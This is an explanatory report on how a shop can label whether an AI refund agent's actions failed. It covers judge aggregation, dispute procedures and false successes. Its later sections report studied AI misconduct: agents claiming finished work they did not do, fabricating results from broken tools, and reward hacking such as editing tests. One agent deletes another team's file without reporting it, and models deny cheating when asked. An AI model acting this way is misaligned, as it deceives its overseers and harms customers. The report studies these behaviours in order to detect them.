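Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each evaluator's error rates separately for true successes and true failures, because an evaluator may be good at recognizing successes and bad at catching failures. It uses expectation-maximization, the same alternating procedure that Yoshikawa and Imai applied to late purchases. The calculation can start by treating the majority's verdicts as correct and estimating each evaluator's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recompute each action's probability of failure, and repeats both steps with the new probabilities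 until the estimates stop changing much.

The resulting probabilities can overrule a majority. Suppose a payment check flags 90% of failures and two chat judges each flag 20%. All three wrongly flag 1% of successes. The payment check flags a certain refund, and both chat judges pass it. With a failure rate of 4%, the two possibilities have these weights:

$$\text{failure: } 0.04 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.0230$$

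$$\text{success: } 0.96 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.0094$$

The probability of failure is $0.0230/(0.0230+0.0094)$, or 71%, even though two of the three evaluators voted for success.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't reveal whether the evidence is missing or contradictory. *Subjective logic*, which Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, explains, keeps the two apart. For the claim that a refund is a failure, it records a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. It also uses a base rate $a$, the probability of failure before anyone has looked at the evidence. If $r$ pieces of evidence support the claim and $s$ pieces oppose it, let $T$ be the number of pieces plus two, $T = r + s + 2$. Then

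$$b = r/T, \qquad d = s/T, \qquad u = 2/T,$$

and the probability of failure is $b + a\,u$. With a base rate of 4%, this gives:

| Evidence for failure | Evidence against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 42% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 46% |

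The last two rows have similar probabilities, but the shop should handle them differently. It should look for more evidence when it has only two pieces on one side and one on the other. When there are ten on each side, more of the same is unlikely to help, so a person should decide.

These formulas give every piece of evidence the same weight. In the payment check example, one piece of evidence supports failure and two oppose it, so the formulas give a 22% probability of failure instead of 71%. Jøsang's system can discount evidence from less reliable sources, but the shop must first find out how reliable each source is.

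In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) object that the three numbers only express a range, since any two determine the third. With two pieces of evidence for failure and one against, the probability of failure ranges from 40% to 80%. They also find defects in the rule for combining opinions from different sources. A team could get most of the benefit of subjective logic by recording a probability and the amount of evidence behind it.

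### Shared blind spots

All these ways of combining verdicts can fail badly when evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C are one language model under two names, so they always agree, and each is right 70% of the time. A is right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 66% of the refunds. The agreement formula then estimates accuracy at 66% for A and 100% for B and C, ranking the best evaluator last. Subjective logic would count the copies as two pieces of evidence, and Jøsang warns against counting one hidden source twice.

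Different language models aren't copies of one another, but their errors overlap. A common way to measure the loss is the effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9%. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items in Kohli's main dataset, while a simple majority was right on 72.0%. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the majority.

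Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous even to people, but the correlation was just as high on a task with clear right answers. Stronger models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models.

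Adding weaker judges to a panel can make its votes more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

A shop will probably gain more from evaluators that use different evidence than from evaluators that use the same evidence. Three language models that read the same polite chat can all miss a payment to the wrong account, while a check of the payment record doesn't depend on the chat. But if both the payment check and the chat judges take the customer's identity from the agent's notes, one wrong entry will mislead them all.

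Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. A random sample of 100 refunds handled by the refund agent would contain only about four failures, so the shop should add failures it has already confirmed, including some that no customer reported. It should then check how many of them every evaluator passed.

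## Disputed outcomes: who decides, on what evidence, and when the label is final

The people and companies involved in a refund often gain from having it labeled a success or a failure, while a language-model judge does not. A customer who says her money never came may be paid twice. The *deployer* (the business using the agent, here the shop) owes less if the agent did nothing wrong. The agent's developer would rather blame the shop's instructions than its own model. If a second agent supplied the account number, that agent's trust score depends on which of the two is blamed for the failure.

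When the evidence is unclear but nobody disputes the outcome, looking for more usually helps. In a dispute, each party chooses what evidence to hand over, so the shop needs rules about who has to prove what, and by when.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it may have been much simpler than today's agents. The answer didn't change any records, but a customer spent money because of it, so an operator would want to label it like any other action. The right-hand column shows the label the answer should have had at each stage.

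| Date | What happened | Label for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| November 11, 2022 | Jake Moffatt's grandmother dies. The chatbot tells Moffatt that people who have already traveled can claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt books a flight for $794.98 (Canadian). | Pending, or failure if anyone compares the answer with the airline's policy page |
| November 16–17, 2022 | Moffatt books the return flight for $845.38 and applies for the reduced fare a day later. | Pending |
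| February 5, 2023 | After weeks of emails, Moffatt sends the airline a screenshot of the answer. | Provisional failure |
| February 8, 2023 | An employee admits that the chatbot used "misleading words" but points out that it had linked to the correct policy. | Failure, with only the money still in dispute |
| February 14, 2024 | The tribunal orders Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. | Failure, mature |

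The policy page excluded claims made after travel, so an automatic check of the answer against that page could have caught the mistake on the first day. The airline admitted the mistake after 89 days, and the tribunal ruled after 460. An operator that waited for the ruling would have left the label open for another 371 days after the admission, when nobody still doubted that the answer was misleading. Whether an agent failed is a separate question from who owes money, and it can often be answered much sooner.

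Moffatt had to prove the claim on a balance of probabilities, meaning it was more likely true than not. The screenshot showed what the chatbot had written. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements and that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to check one part against another.

Moffatt's only evidence for the size of the reduced fare was the memory of a phone call in which an employee had put it at about $380 each way. Air Canada could easily have produced the real fare but didn't, so the tribunal drew an *adverse inference*, meaning it assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. It also rejected a defense based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada had described the terms without supplying them.

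The ruling establishes that Air Canada was careless, but not why the chatbot gave that answer. If the airline had given it an outdated policy, the fault was in the policy, and replacing the chatbot would not have helped.

Even this final decision contains arithmetic mistakes. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, but the tribunal replaced Moffatt's correct total with $1,630.36. It also added up one of the reduced fares incorrectly. Based on the tribunal's own component figures, the damages should have been $670.88 instead of $650.88.

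### When a person rejects the agent's work

Some trust systems count a person's refusal against the agent, even though people also turn down work that has nothing wrong with it. The AWS design, for example, caps an agent's safety figure when operators reject many of its proposals.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, investigated how often this happens in software. They started with 11,048 closed pull requests by five coding agents, removed those that only bots had reviewed, and drew a sample of 717 from the remaining 9,799. Two annotators independently read the comments, test results and later changes for each one. The sample contained 353 rejected pull requests:

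- In 126 cases (35.7%), the agent had clearly failed. Tests failed, for example, or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work.
- In 110 cases (31.2%), the reason was something else, such as a duplicate, a newer change that replaced this one, or a long period of inactivity.
- In 117 cases (33.1%), the annotators could find no reason.

At least 35.7% of the rejections were failures. The share is 53% among rejections with a known reason, and it would be 69% overall if every unexplained rejection was also a failure. The study shows that a rejection alone is weak evidence of failure, but it does not show that most rejected work was sound.

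Two other studies used the same collection of pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds, and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reviewed 326 rejected bug fixes.

| Study | Agent's work at fault | No stated reason or no real review |
|---|---|---|
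| Peralta and colleagues | 36% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 24% | 38% |
| Alam and colleagues | 39% | 9% |

The last column varies so much partly because the researchers sorted silent rejections differently. In the sample used in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejections came without clear feedback. The share of clear failures varies less, between a quarter and two fifths.

Counting rejections as failures can also distort comparisons between agents. Peralta and colleagues found that projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. But only 24% of Devin's sampled rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying each agent's two rates gives clear failure rates of about 11% for Devin and 14% for Codex, a difference that could be due to chance. A trust score based on rejections would rate Devin far below Codex. Many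 of Devin's rejections may reflect how projects handle stale work. Alam and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 rejected Devin fixes they sampled had been closed for inactivity.

Acceptance is also an unreliable sign that the agent succeeded. Reviewers had added their own corrections to 28 of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, and a score based on merges would credit the agent with those corrections. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days.

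An operator who rejects a proposed refund could choose a reason from a short list: wrong, duplicate, no longer needed, or other. Only "wrong" should count as a failure. A rejection without a reason should be labeled undetermined, and if such rejections become common, the shop should ask its operators why they aren't giving reasons.

### Card payments: the chargeback

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment after a dispute. The dispute runs between two banks, the *issuer*, which gave the customer her card, and the *acquirer*, which handles payments for the shop. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes these steps:

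| Step | What happens | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|
| First chargeback | The issuer returns the payment and explains why. Only an issuer can start the process. | Issuer |
| Second presentment | The acquirer accepts the loss or objects with documents. | Acquirer, if it objects |
| Pre-arbitration | The issuer replies. An acquirer that does nothing for 30 days loses. | Issuer, if the acquirer gives in or stays silent |
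| Arbitration | The issuer asks for a ruling. If the acquirer does nothing for 10 days, the system records an objection and the case goes ahead. | Acquirer, until the ruling |
| Ruling | Mastercard decides from the documents and its own rules. | The winner |
| Appeal | The loser has 45 days to ask Mastercard to reconsider. | The winner, unless Mastercard changes its ruling |

Deadlines and evidence depend on the type of complaint. Suppose the refund agent sends a customer a refund receipt dated June 1, but the money never arrives. Under Visa's (2024) rules, her bank must normally wait 15 days before starting a dispute, in case the payment is slow. It must start the dispute by September 29, 120 days after the date on the receipt, and no later than 540 days after the original purchase. The receipt is enough evidence to open the case. The shop can respond by proving that it paid the refund,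 that the claim is invalid or that the customer has dropped it.

US law gives credit-card holders further rights. According to *What do I do if I dispute a charge on my credit card account?*, from the OCC, a US bank regulator, a customer's notice must reach the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. The bank has 30 days to acknowledge it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the bank must resolve the matter within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, and the customer may withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

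Chargebacks settle many disputes, but the result is often weak evidence of who was right. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard, found that customers win nine out of ten disputes. Some of them are disputing purchases they really made, which the industry calls *friendly fraud*. Banks have a reason to side with customers, since those who win tend to use the card more. A fifth of banks don't track how many payments each customer disputes.

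Shops often lose chargebacks because contesting them isn't worth the money. Merchants told Escalent's researchers that each chargeback they handled cost them $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal work. A shop that spends close to $128 to defend an $80 refund loses money even if it wins. Visa advises merchants that accepting a dispute may save them the expense of contesting it. If the shop labeled every lost chargeback as an agent failure, the labels would mostly reflect the cost of contesting disputes rather than the agent's performance.

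According to the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a lender can correct a claimed billing error without investigating it, and doing so creates no presumption that an error occurred. Similarly, a shop could pay a customer to close her claim but leave the label on the agent's action undetermined until someone looks at the evidence.

Chargebacks also reveal only some kinds of failure. Customers don't dispute refunds that were too large, so an agent that refunds too much would look excellent in these records.

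### Drug safety: the WHO-UMC scale

When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, doctors often can't tell whether the medicine was the cause. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the WHO's international database of suspected side effects, developed a six-category scale for this question. The scale also works well for judging whether an agent's action caused the harm that followed it, such as when a customer's loyalty points vanish the day after the refund agent cancels her subscription.

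| Category | A suspected side effect | The missing points |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the illness, and it fades when the patient stops the drug. If needed, restarting the drug brings it back. | The log shows that the cancellation deleted the points, and a test account loses its points the same way |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping. | Undoing the cancellation restores the points, and nothing else changed |
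| Possible | The timing fits, but another illness or drug could be the cause. | The shop also updated its loyalty program that night |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else is a plausible cause. | The points had begun to disappear a day earlier |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining new data. | The shop is waiting for the loyalty program's log |
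| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it. | The log no longer exists |

The last two categories match the labels "pending" and "undetermined". A team that uses "pending" for both will collect cases that no one can ever decide. It should set a deadline for the evidence in each pending case and change the label to "undetermined" if the evidence hasn't arrived by then.

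The scale works without a claimant, a burden of proof or a deadline because it is meant to sort reports, and one report seldom decides anything. Safety officials look for patterns across many reports. A shop can do the same. Ten "possible" cases that all follow cancellations would justify an investigation, even if no single case would justify a failure label.

Its main weakness is that words such as "plausible" and "unlikely" leave a lot to judgment, so two assessors often put the same case in different categories. The categories also have no probabilities attached, so a shop can't estimate a failure rate by adding up "possible" cases. Few patients restart a drug that seemed to harm them, so the strongest evidence is usually missing. This evidence is easier to get for agents, because an engineer can often repeat an action safely on a test account.

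### Bonded challenges

A program on a blockchain that pays out bets needs to learn who won, and a service that supplies such facts is called an *oracle*. UMA, one such service, accepts an answer unless someone pays to contest it:

1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a sum of money, the *bond*.
2. A challenge period begins, often lasting only two hours. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back.
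3. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can deposit an equal bond.
4. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote on the answer over several days.
5. The winner gets back the bond and typically half of the loser's.

For refunds, the shop could propose "success" for each action and let customers challenge it. Suppose a customer has $V$ at stake, both bonds are $B$, and she thinks her chance of winning is $q$. She gains $V + B/2$ if she wins and loses $B$ if she doesn't, so a challenge is worthwhile when

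$$q > \frac{B}{V + 1.5B}.$$

For an $80 refund, a $20 bond deters customers who put their chances of winning below 18%. The threshold rises to 43% with a $100 bond and 62% with a $750 bond. Larger bonds discourage weak claims, but a $750 bond also shuts out anyone who can't spare that much for a few days, however good their case is.

Bonds also give outsiders a reason to look for mistakes, but the average reward per check shrinks as the agent improves. If 4% of the refunds are failures and the bond is $20, an outsider who checks refunds at random and challenges every failure earns an average of 40 cents per check. If the failure rate falls to 0.4%, the average is 4 cents. Few people would check refunds for that, so the remaining failures would go unchallenged and their incorrect labels would become final. An answer may therefore go unchallenged because it is correct or because checking it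 cost more than it was worth.

The final vote is vulnerable too, because voting power comes from owning tokens. In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a bet on the website Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They decided it had, although the two countries had signed no deal. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. A party with enough at stake may find it cheaper to buy influence over the judges than to lose the dispute.

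### Choosing the rules

The shop's team that runs the agent should not decide disputes about it, since a failure label makes that team look bad, and neither should the developer. For an $80 refund, someone in another department is probably independent enough. Large losses, or disputes between the shop and the developer over who was at fault, call for an outside arbitrator whom both accepted in advance.

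The burden of proof should depend on who holds the evidence. A customer can show a receipt, a screenshot or an account statement that doesn't list the payment. She can't show the shop's payment log, so once she has made a plausible case, the shop should have to produce it. If the log is missing, a tribunal following the approach in Moffatt's case would assume that it favored the customer. That is a fair way to decide who pays, and it discourages shops from losing logs. But the agent may have had nothing to do with losing the log. In that case, the shop should pay the customer and label the agent's action undetermined, unless keeping the log was part of the agent's job.

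The label should normally stay pending while a dispute is open. If every complaint immediately counted as a failure, a competitor could put an AgentCap agent in the sandbox in an afternoon by filing three false complaints in a row. But if complaints had no effect until someone decided them, the shop could protect its agent by deciding slowly. A deadline for the shop prevents this. If it hasn't produced its evidence within, say, 14 days, the label becomes a provisional failure. Mastercard's 30-day rule puts similar pressure on acquirers.

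The date a label becomes final has to allow for deadlines set by outsiders. A 30-day waiting window for a refund made on June 1 closes on July 1, but the customer's bank can start a chargeback until late September. The shop can treat the label as mature in July and still reopen it if a chargeback or new evidence arrives. It also needs an end date, after which it might reopen a case only for fraud or hidden evidence. Without one, it could never rely on its older records.

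Appeals should go to someone who did not make the first decision. Appeals take time, so the shop could limit them to larger sums and to cases with new evidence. Arithmetic and clerical errors should have a quicker route. Moffatt lost $20 to mistakes that a second reader could have found in minutes, and few people would start a formal appeal over that amount.

False complaints are harder to control without discouraging honest ones. Asking customers to contact the shop first takes little effort and resolves many cases. Escalent reports that customers bypass the merchant in 75% of disputes, but that merchants resolve 44% of the inquiries they do receive by answering the question. The shop can also keep a record of how each customer's past claims turned out.

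A company can estimate how many claims are valid without investigating every one. Suppose it receives 30 claims a week, of which 20 are valid, and pays them all. If it labels all 30 as failures, it records a failure rate of 3%, when counting only the valid claims would give 2%. If it instead investigates six randomly chosen claims a week, after ten weeks it will have checked 60 and found about 40 valid. It can then estimate that between 55% and 79% of all claims are valid, and correct its failure rate accordingly.

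Parties may also stay silent out of self-interest. A customer who receives $800 instead of $80 has a good reason to say nothing, as does an agent that notices another agent's mistake if reporting it would lower its own trust score. The shop should count silence against a party only if that party knew about the dispute, held relevant evidence and had time to produce it. A customer who never learned that her refund was misdirected meets none of these conditions, so her silence is not evidence that the agent succeeded.

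## Failures that look like success

A *false success* is a failed action that the agent reports as completed. For example, a customer asks the refund agent for her $80 back. The payment system rejects the request, but the agent tells her the refund has gone through. She stops asking, and a shop that relies on the agent's closing message labels the action a success. An automatic check can produce the same wrong label if it tests something other than the outcome, such as whether the payment system replied.

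### Agents that report work they haven't done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. The agents were built on eight families of models and served simulated airline, shop and telecom customers. The benchmark checks the end state to identify failures, without relying on what the agent wrote.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures on airline and shop tasks. In most of the other failures, the agent admitted it couldn't finish or ended with an ambiguous message. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state, false successes made up only 3% of failures. A second party who can check may prevent false reports, but Advani found only 15 false successes in telecom, and telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

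Advani also examined 1,879 failed attempts from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated email, payment and shopping accounts. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and they recorded success in 75.8% of the failures. That figure excludes attempts that ended without a verdict and two agent designs that always recorded success. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

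Some models misreport far more often than others. On τ²-bench, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Such differences would distort any trust score based on agents' own reports. Suppose two agents both fail on 4% of their actions, but one reports 13% of its failures as successes and the other 79%. A shop that believes both will record failure rates of 3.5% and 0.8%. Their AgentCap scores will average 0.48 and 0.80, so the agent that misreports more will get more freedom.

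### Why language-model judges miss false successes

Im's judge passed most failed conversations, and Advani's results suggest this is a common weakness. He tested five judge models with five sets of instructions and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones.

The measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every conversation a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three real ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the false success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

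The best result from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving Claude the benchmark's full task specification did not help.

The judges treated confident wording as evidence that the work was done. They were more likely to flag agents that reported failure than agents that failed but reported success. AppWorld's agents write no closing message, but the judges seemed to treat a long series of calls to other software as a sign of completion. Their best AUROC there was 0.54, even when the prompt included a reminder that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change by only reading data.

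Much simpler programs did better than the judges. One counts the words and word pairs in a conversation, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and learns from past cases which ones accompany false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. A similar program that used the sequence of calls instead of the text scored 0.95 on AppWorld, where the strongest signs of false success were repeated requests to read data, with no changes made before the agent reported that it was done. These programs had learned from cases with verified outcomes, whereas the judges relied on what finished work usually looks like.

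The 0.95 figure is less useful than it sounds because the AppWorld data contained only false successes and admitted failures. A shop already knows which failures its agent has admitted, but it still needs to tell false successes from real ones.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, the word-counting program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half of the conversations in the judge's sample were false successes, so flagging 10% could have caught at most about a fifth of them. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

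Half of the conversations that the program flagged were false alarms. With the same error rates, it would flag about 80 of the refund agent's 1,000 weekly actions, and 29 of those would be failures. A person who checked 80 actions at random would find about three failures. The program is therefore a good way to choose which actions a person should check, but its output shouldn't be the label.

The program also needs examples from the shop's own conversations. A program trained on airline conversations and tested on shop ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, it scored 0.79 to 0.83.

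### Tools that answer a different question

Some false successes start in the software that the agent calls. Programs send each other requests through an *API* (application programming interface), which defines what they can ask for and how. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found that many commercial APIs return a normal response to a request that they couldn't interpret. They sent these four requests to a service that searches for people by job and company size:

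| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No limit | 160,884 |

The service uses "vp" for vice presidents and a comma to separate the two ends of a range. When the request used "vice_president", the service returned an empty list, as if no such people existed. When the company-size range had a hyphen, the service did not apply the size limit and returned companies of every size. None of the responses contained an error message.

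Li and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to services from 27 vendors. When a service published its rules in a form that software could check, all 111 wrong requests produced an error. When the rule was stated only in a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 wrong requests produced a normal-looking response.

Agents rarely recovered from these silent failures. When twelve models worked on ordinary tasks with such services, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different term in only 11 of those runs (12%), and none of the new terms worked. It told the user that nothing matched in 41% of the 94 runs and made up a figure in 12%. Most answers expressed some doubt. On the worst field, publishing the accepted terms in machine-readable form cut failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

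The rates depend heavily on the service. The agents never got a false empty result from two other vendors' services. But one of those two described car condition only as "used or new", and when users wanted certified pre-owned cars, the agents asked for used ones in all 23 attempts and got plausible lists of the wrong cars.

Li and colleagues disclose that they work for or with the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors. The refund agent could have the same problem if it searched the order system for "returned" parcels when the system's term was "received". It would get an empty list and tell the customer that her coat hadn't arrived.

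Incomplete data can also make a failure look like success. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the files, databases and web services that four agents were using. Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, between 6% and 26%, depending on the agent, ended in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. Agents fabricated answers in 15% of runs when the system denied them access, but in 38% when it returned only part of the data, possibly because partial data can look complete. For example, one agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

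In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research APIs. They then asked agents to count the catalog records that met certain conditions, while the server gave wrong counts. Agents built on seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Even a warning may not stop an agent from making this kind of error.

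In one version of the test, a language-model judge saw evidence that the count was inconsistent and warned the agent. The agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged. When the warning was a plain automatic one instead, they did so in 64.4% of warned runs. Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2% on average, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models.

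The problem persists in newer models. A warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent will act on a warning, and recording the warning in the log doesn't make the answer safer.

### Silent failures in a working system

Most of this evidence comes from staged tests, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in one working system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and summaries. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, and nearly all kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the problem by reading what the assistant had sent.

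In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up in a file that should have contained findings from the owner's notes. A language model read the file and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The assistant then sent the analysis in its routine digest.

In the incident that lasted 60 days, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system blocked access. It also blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. A label of "no problem found" is likewise worthless if the evaluator couldn't open the payment record.

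A mismatch in field names caused 67 of the checks to run empty code for months, so they always passed. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. A shop could test its evaluator the same way, by creating a failed refund on a test account and checking that the evaluator labels it a failure.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from happening again. Automatic checks mostly cover failures that someone has already thought of.

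These figures describe a single system with one owner, who may be unusually attentive. Wu counted only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, and this selection partly explains the tests' poor record. Wu classified the incidents with help from the AI model Claude and without independent reviewers. The figures also leave out failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

The 70% may be hard to reproduce in a shop, because the person reading the assistant's messages was also the person they were meant for and knew roughly what they should contain. A shop employee who reads a polite chat about a refund doesn't know whether the money arrived.

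### Passing the check without doing the work

A check can also pass because it covers too little. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on writing or repairing code with security problems. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available functional tests but still had a confirmed security flaw. One task required an agent to stop attackers from inserting commands into a program. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer agents may do better.

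An agent may also exploit such a gap, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It could edit a test so that it always passes, or meet a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, and these are some of the results, including figures that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported from the tracker:

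| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have labeled the action a success.

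The large differences between models are more informative than the small ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. As Faisal notes, Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. A shop can't use these rates as estimates for its own refund agent, because that agent's tasks and checks will be different.

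Cheating also depends on what agents know about the check and about each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, a third cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, as did 34% of those that saw a teammate's cheat rejected by an AI reviewer. One false success in a shared record can therefore lead to many more, and correcting its label may not be enough if other agents can still see how the cheat worked.

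Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models, all five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Reading the full record of the agent's work is better, but can still miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automatic tool to search records of past agent evaluations, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

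### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

An *independent state check* looks directly at what the action should have changed. After each refund, a separate program could check with the payment provider whether the payment exists, how much it was and which account received it, then compare the results with the original order. This takes one or two requests per refund and no language model, and it would immediately catch the rejected $80 payment.

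If the program didn't compare the refund with the original order, it would count a refund to the wrong customer as a success, as Im's write check would.

Sometimes the shop has no record of the correct answer, but it can still test whether the answers are consistent. Dip and colleagues use a simple rule for counts. For any two conditions $A$ and $B$,

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A),$$

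where $N$ is the number of records that meet the conditions. Suppose a customer has 12 orders and the agent asks how many she has returned. The order system ignores the word "returned" and answers 12. The checking program then asks how many she has not returned, and the system ignores that condition as well and answers 12 again. Since 12 + 12 isn't 12, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

In Dip and colleagues' tests, the software that ran the agent's requests withheld any count that failed this check, and the agent could report only counts that had passed. Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% for the open models and to at most 1.4% for each of the three GPT-5.6 models. The open models' accuracy on tasks without faults stayed the same.

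The main drawback is that the agent answers fewer questions. When the server was faulty, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent nearly always replied that it couldn't determine the count. If a quarter of tasks involved a faulty server, the agent would answer 67% of all tasks instead of 90%, but 3.3% of its answers would be wrong instead of 24.6%. Each check also requires two extra requests. For refunds, the operator would have to send the unanswered cases to a person.

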